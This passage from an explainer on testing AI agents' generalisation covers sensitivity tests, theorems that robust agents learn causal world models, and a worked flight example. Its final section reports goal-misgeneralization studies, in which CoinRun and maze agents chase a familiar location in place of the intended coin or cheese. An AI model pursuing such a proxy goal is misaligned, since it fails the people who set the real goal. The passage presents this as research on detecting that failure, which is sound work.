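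| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | Dividing scarce vaccines among hospitals |

Chollet argues that testing an agent on unseen CoinRun levels measures only local generalisation, because the new levels come from the same known distribution as the old ones. The same is true of most tests with reworded instructions, new date formats or different colours.

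A sensitivity test supports conclusions about the kind of change it samples. If an agent handles 300 randomly chosen rewordings without a failure, its failure rate on rewordings of that kind is probably below 1%, since an agent with a 1% failure rate would have a 95% chance of failing at least once. The test doesn't put a limit on the agent's failure rate when the task involves a strike or a new refund policy, because none of the 300 cases included either.

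An agent that copes worse with small changes can still do better on large ones. In the robot results from LIBERO-PRO, the trained Qwen model handled restyled objects less well than the policy π0.5, but it completed a new task in a familiar scene more often than not, while π0.5 almost never did. Recognising a restyled bowl and following a new instruction are different skills, so sensitivity to one change is a poor guide to sensitivity to the other.

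Chollet also distinguishes generalisation to situations that are new to the system from generalisation to situations that are new to both the system and its developers. A system may handle cases that weren't part of its training because its developers anticipated them, for instance by writing code that converts every known date format. Testing for the second kind of generalisation requires tasks that the developers didn't know about. Outsiders rarely know what a company has prepared its model for, so they can easily mistake careful preparation for broad generalisation.

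### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that succeeds under a very wide range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which things affect which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to work out what would happen if someone changed one of them.

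In the proof, the agent makes a single decision, aiming for the best expected result. Its regret is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible one. Each change is either an intervention or a mixture of interventions. An intervention sets or shifts one part of the environment, such as the weather, in a way that doesn't depend on the other parts. In a mixture, each of several interventions happens with a known probability. The agent is told about each change before it decides.

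If the agent has zero regret under all these changes, someone who sees only its decisions can reconstruct the exact causal model of everything that affects the result. If its regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows roughly in proportion to the regret.

A simple example shows how this is possible. A passenger can take a tight connection, worth 10 points if she makes it and 0 if she doesn't, or a later direct flight, which is always worth 6. Let m be her chance of making the connection in a storm. The agent is told that with probability r the second flight will wait for her, so that she is certain to make it, and that otherwise there will be a storm. The expected value of the tight connection is

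10r + 10(1 − r)m.

An agent with zero regret chooses the tight connection when this is above 6. We can raise r gradually to find where its choice switches. If it switches at r = 0.5, then 5 + 5m = 6, so m is 0.2.

We can do the same for clear weather, this time letting r be the probability that she is certain to miss the connection. If m′ is her chance of making it in clear weather, the tight connection is worth 10(1 − r)m′. A switch at r = 1/3 means that m′ is 0.9. We can therefore infer from the agent's choices that a storm cuts her chance from 90% to 20%, without asking it about storms. If it had switched slightly too early in the storm example, at r = 0.45, we would have estimated m as 0.27. Its regret would never have exceeded 0.4 points, so a small error in its decisions would have produced a small error in the reconstructed model.

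The theorem makes some strong assumptions. The agent must do well under interventions on every relevant part of the environment, and its decision must not affect the environment. The theorem also excludes a few finely tuned environments in which some causes never affect the best decision. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as robots.

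Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Each goal can require up to n steps in sequence, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action in one situation leads to another. Someone who observes the agent's choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

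√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is about 14 percentage points for goals of up to 11 steps and 4.5 points for goals of up to 101 steps. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate models. An agent that pursues only immediate results provably needs no such model.

Later proofs relaxed these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything in their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over a set of tasks, which is closer to what benchmarks measure.

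*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this line of work to the good regulator theorem of 1970, according to which every good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the controller in that theorem can take the same action whatever happens, which hardly counts as having a model. The newer theorems avoid this problem by requiring the agent to do well in cases where different actions are best.

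### What one failure or many successes can prove

The theorem shows that an agent with low regret under enough changes has a causal model. An agent that fails under one change may still have such a model. It may know how its environment works but plan badly, or its scaffold may fail. It may also not notice what has changed. In the theorem, the agent is told about every change, whereas nobody told agent B about the new date format. Telling B about the format and rerunning the test would show whether B failed because it hadn't noticed the change.

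Richens and colleagues found direct evidence that an agent can fail at some goals and still have a good model of its environment. They trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five possible actions. The agents failed completely on some goals at every goal length tested. Even so, the model recovered from the agents' choices was accurate on average, as long as the agents did fairly well on long goals overall. Repeated failures on many tasks that depend on the same causal link would be better evidence that an agent doesn't know about that link.

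Passing a narrow set of variants also proves little. Suppose an agent correctly handles a thousand rewordings of the same request. The best action never changes, so there is no switching point like the ones in the flight example, and the agent could know nothing about storms. To learn about an agent's causal knowledge, a tester needs changes that alter the right action. Nayebi points out more generally that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between things its goals never test. Similarly, *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that success with a limited set of actions requires only a partial model covering those actions.

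An agent can succeed at a wide range of goals without knowing every causal relationship in its environment. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to changed environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. For example, an airline's agent might correctly predict how delays and staff shortages will develop after each of its actions without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know this only if someone intervened, for example by hiring more staff.

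People also disagree about what it means for an agent to have a model. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the theorem concerns only behaviour. An outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, but this doesn't prove that the agent contains a separate model and consults it. Richens and colleagues likewise say that their result doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan. This may not matter for predicting an agent's behaviour, but it matters more to someone who hopes to find the model inside the agent and inspect it.

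### Low sensitivity without generalisation

An agent can also score almost the same on originals and variants without having learned anything that generalises. It may fail nearly every task in both versions, or it may ignore its input, like the robot policies that repeat a familiar movement whatever the instruction.

Training on the variants is harder to interpret, because the agent does succeed on them. Whether it has learned something more general depends on how it handles variation it didn't train on. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could also collect coins elsewhere, so the training had taught it more than a list of positions.

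The same approach worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese placed somewhere in the upper right. The agents kept relying on its usual location until the area where it could appear became quite large, so a little variation in training is not always enough. To check whether it is enough for B, the airline could train B's model on three date formats and test it on a fourth. If B passed, it would have learned more than the three formats, but it might still sort fares as text.
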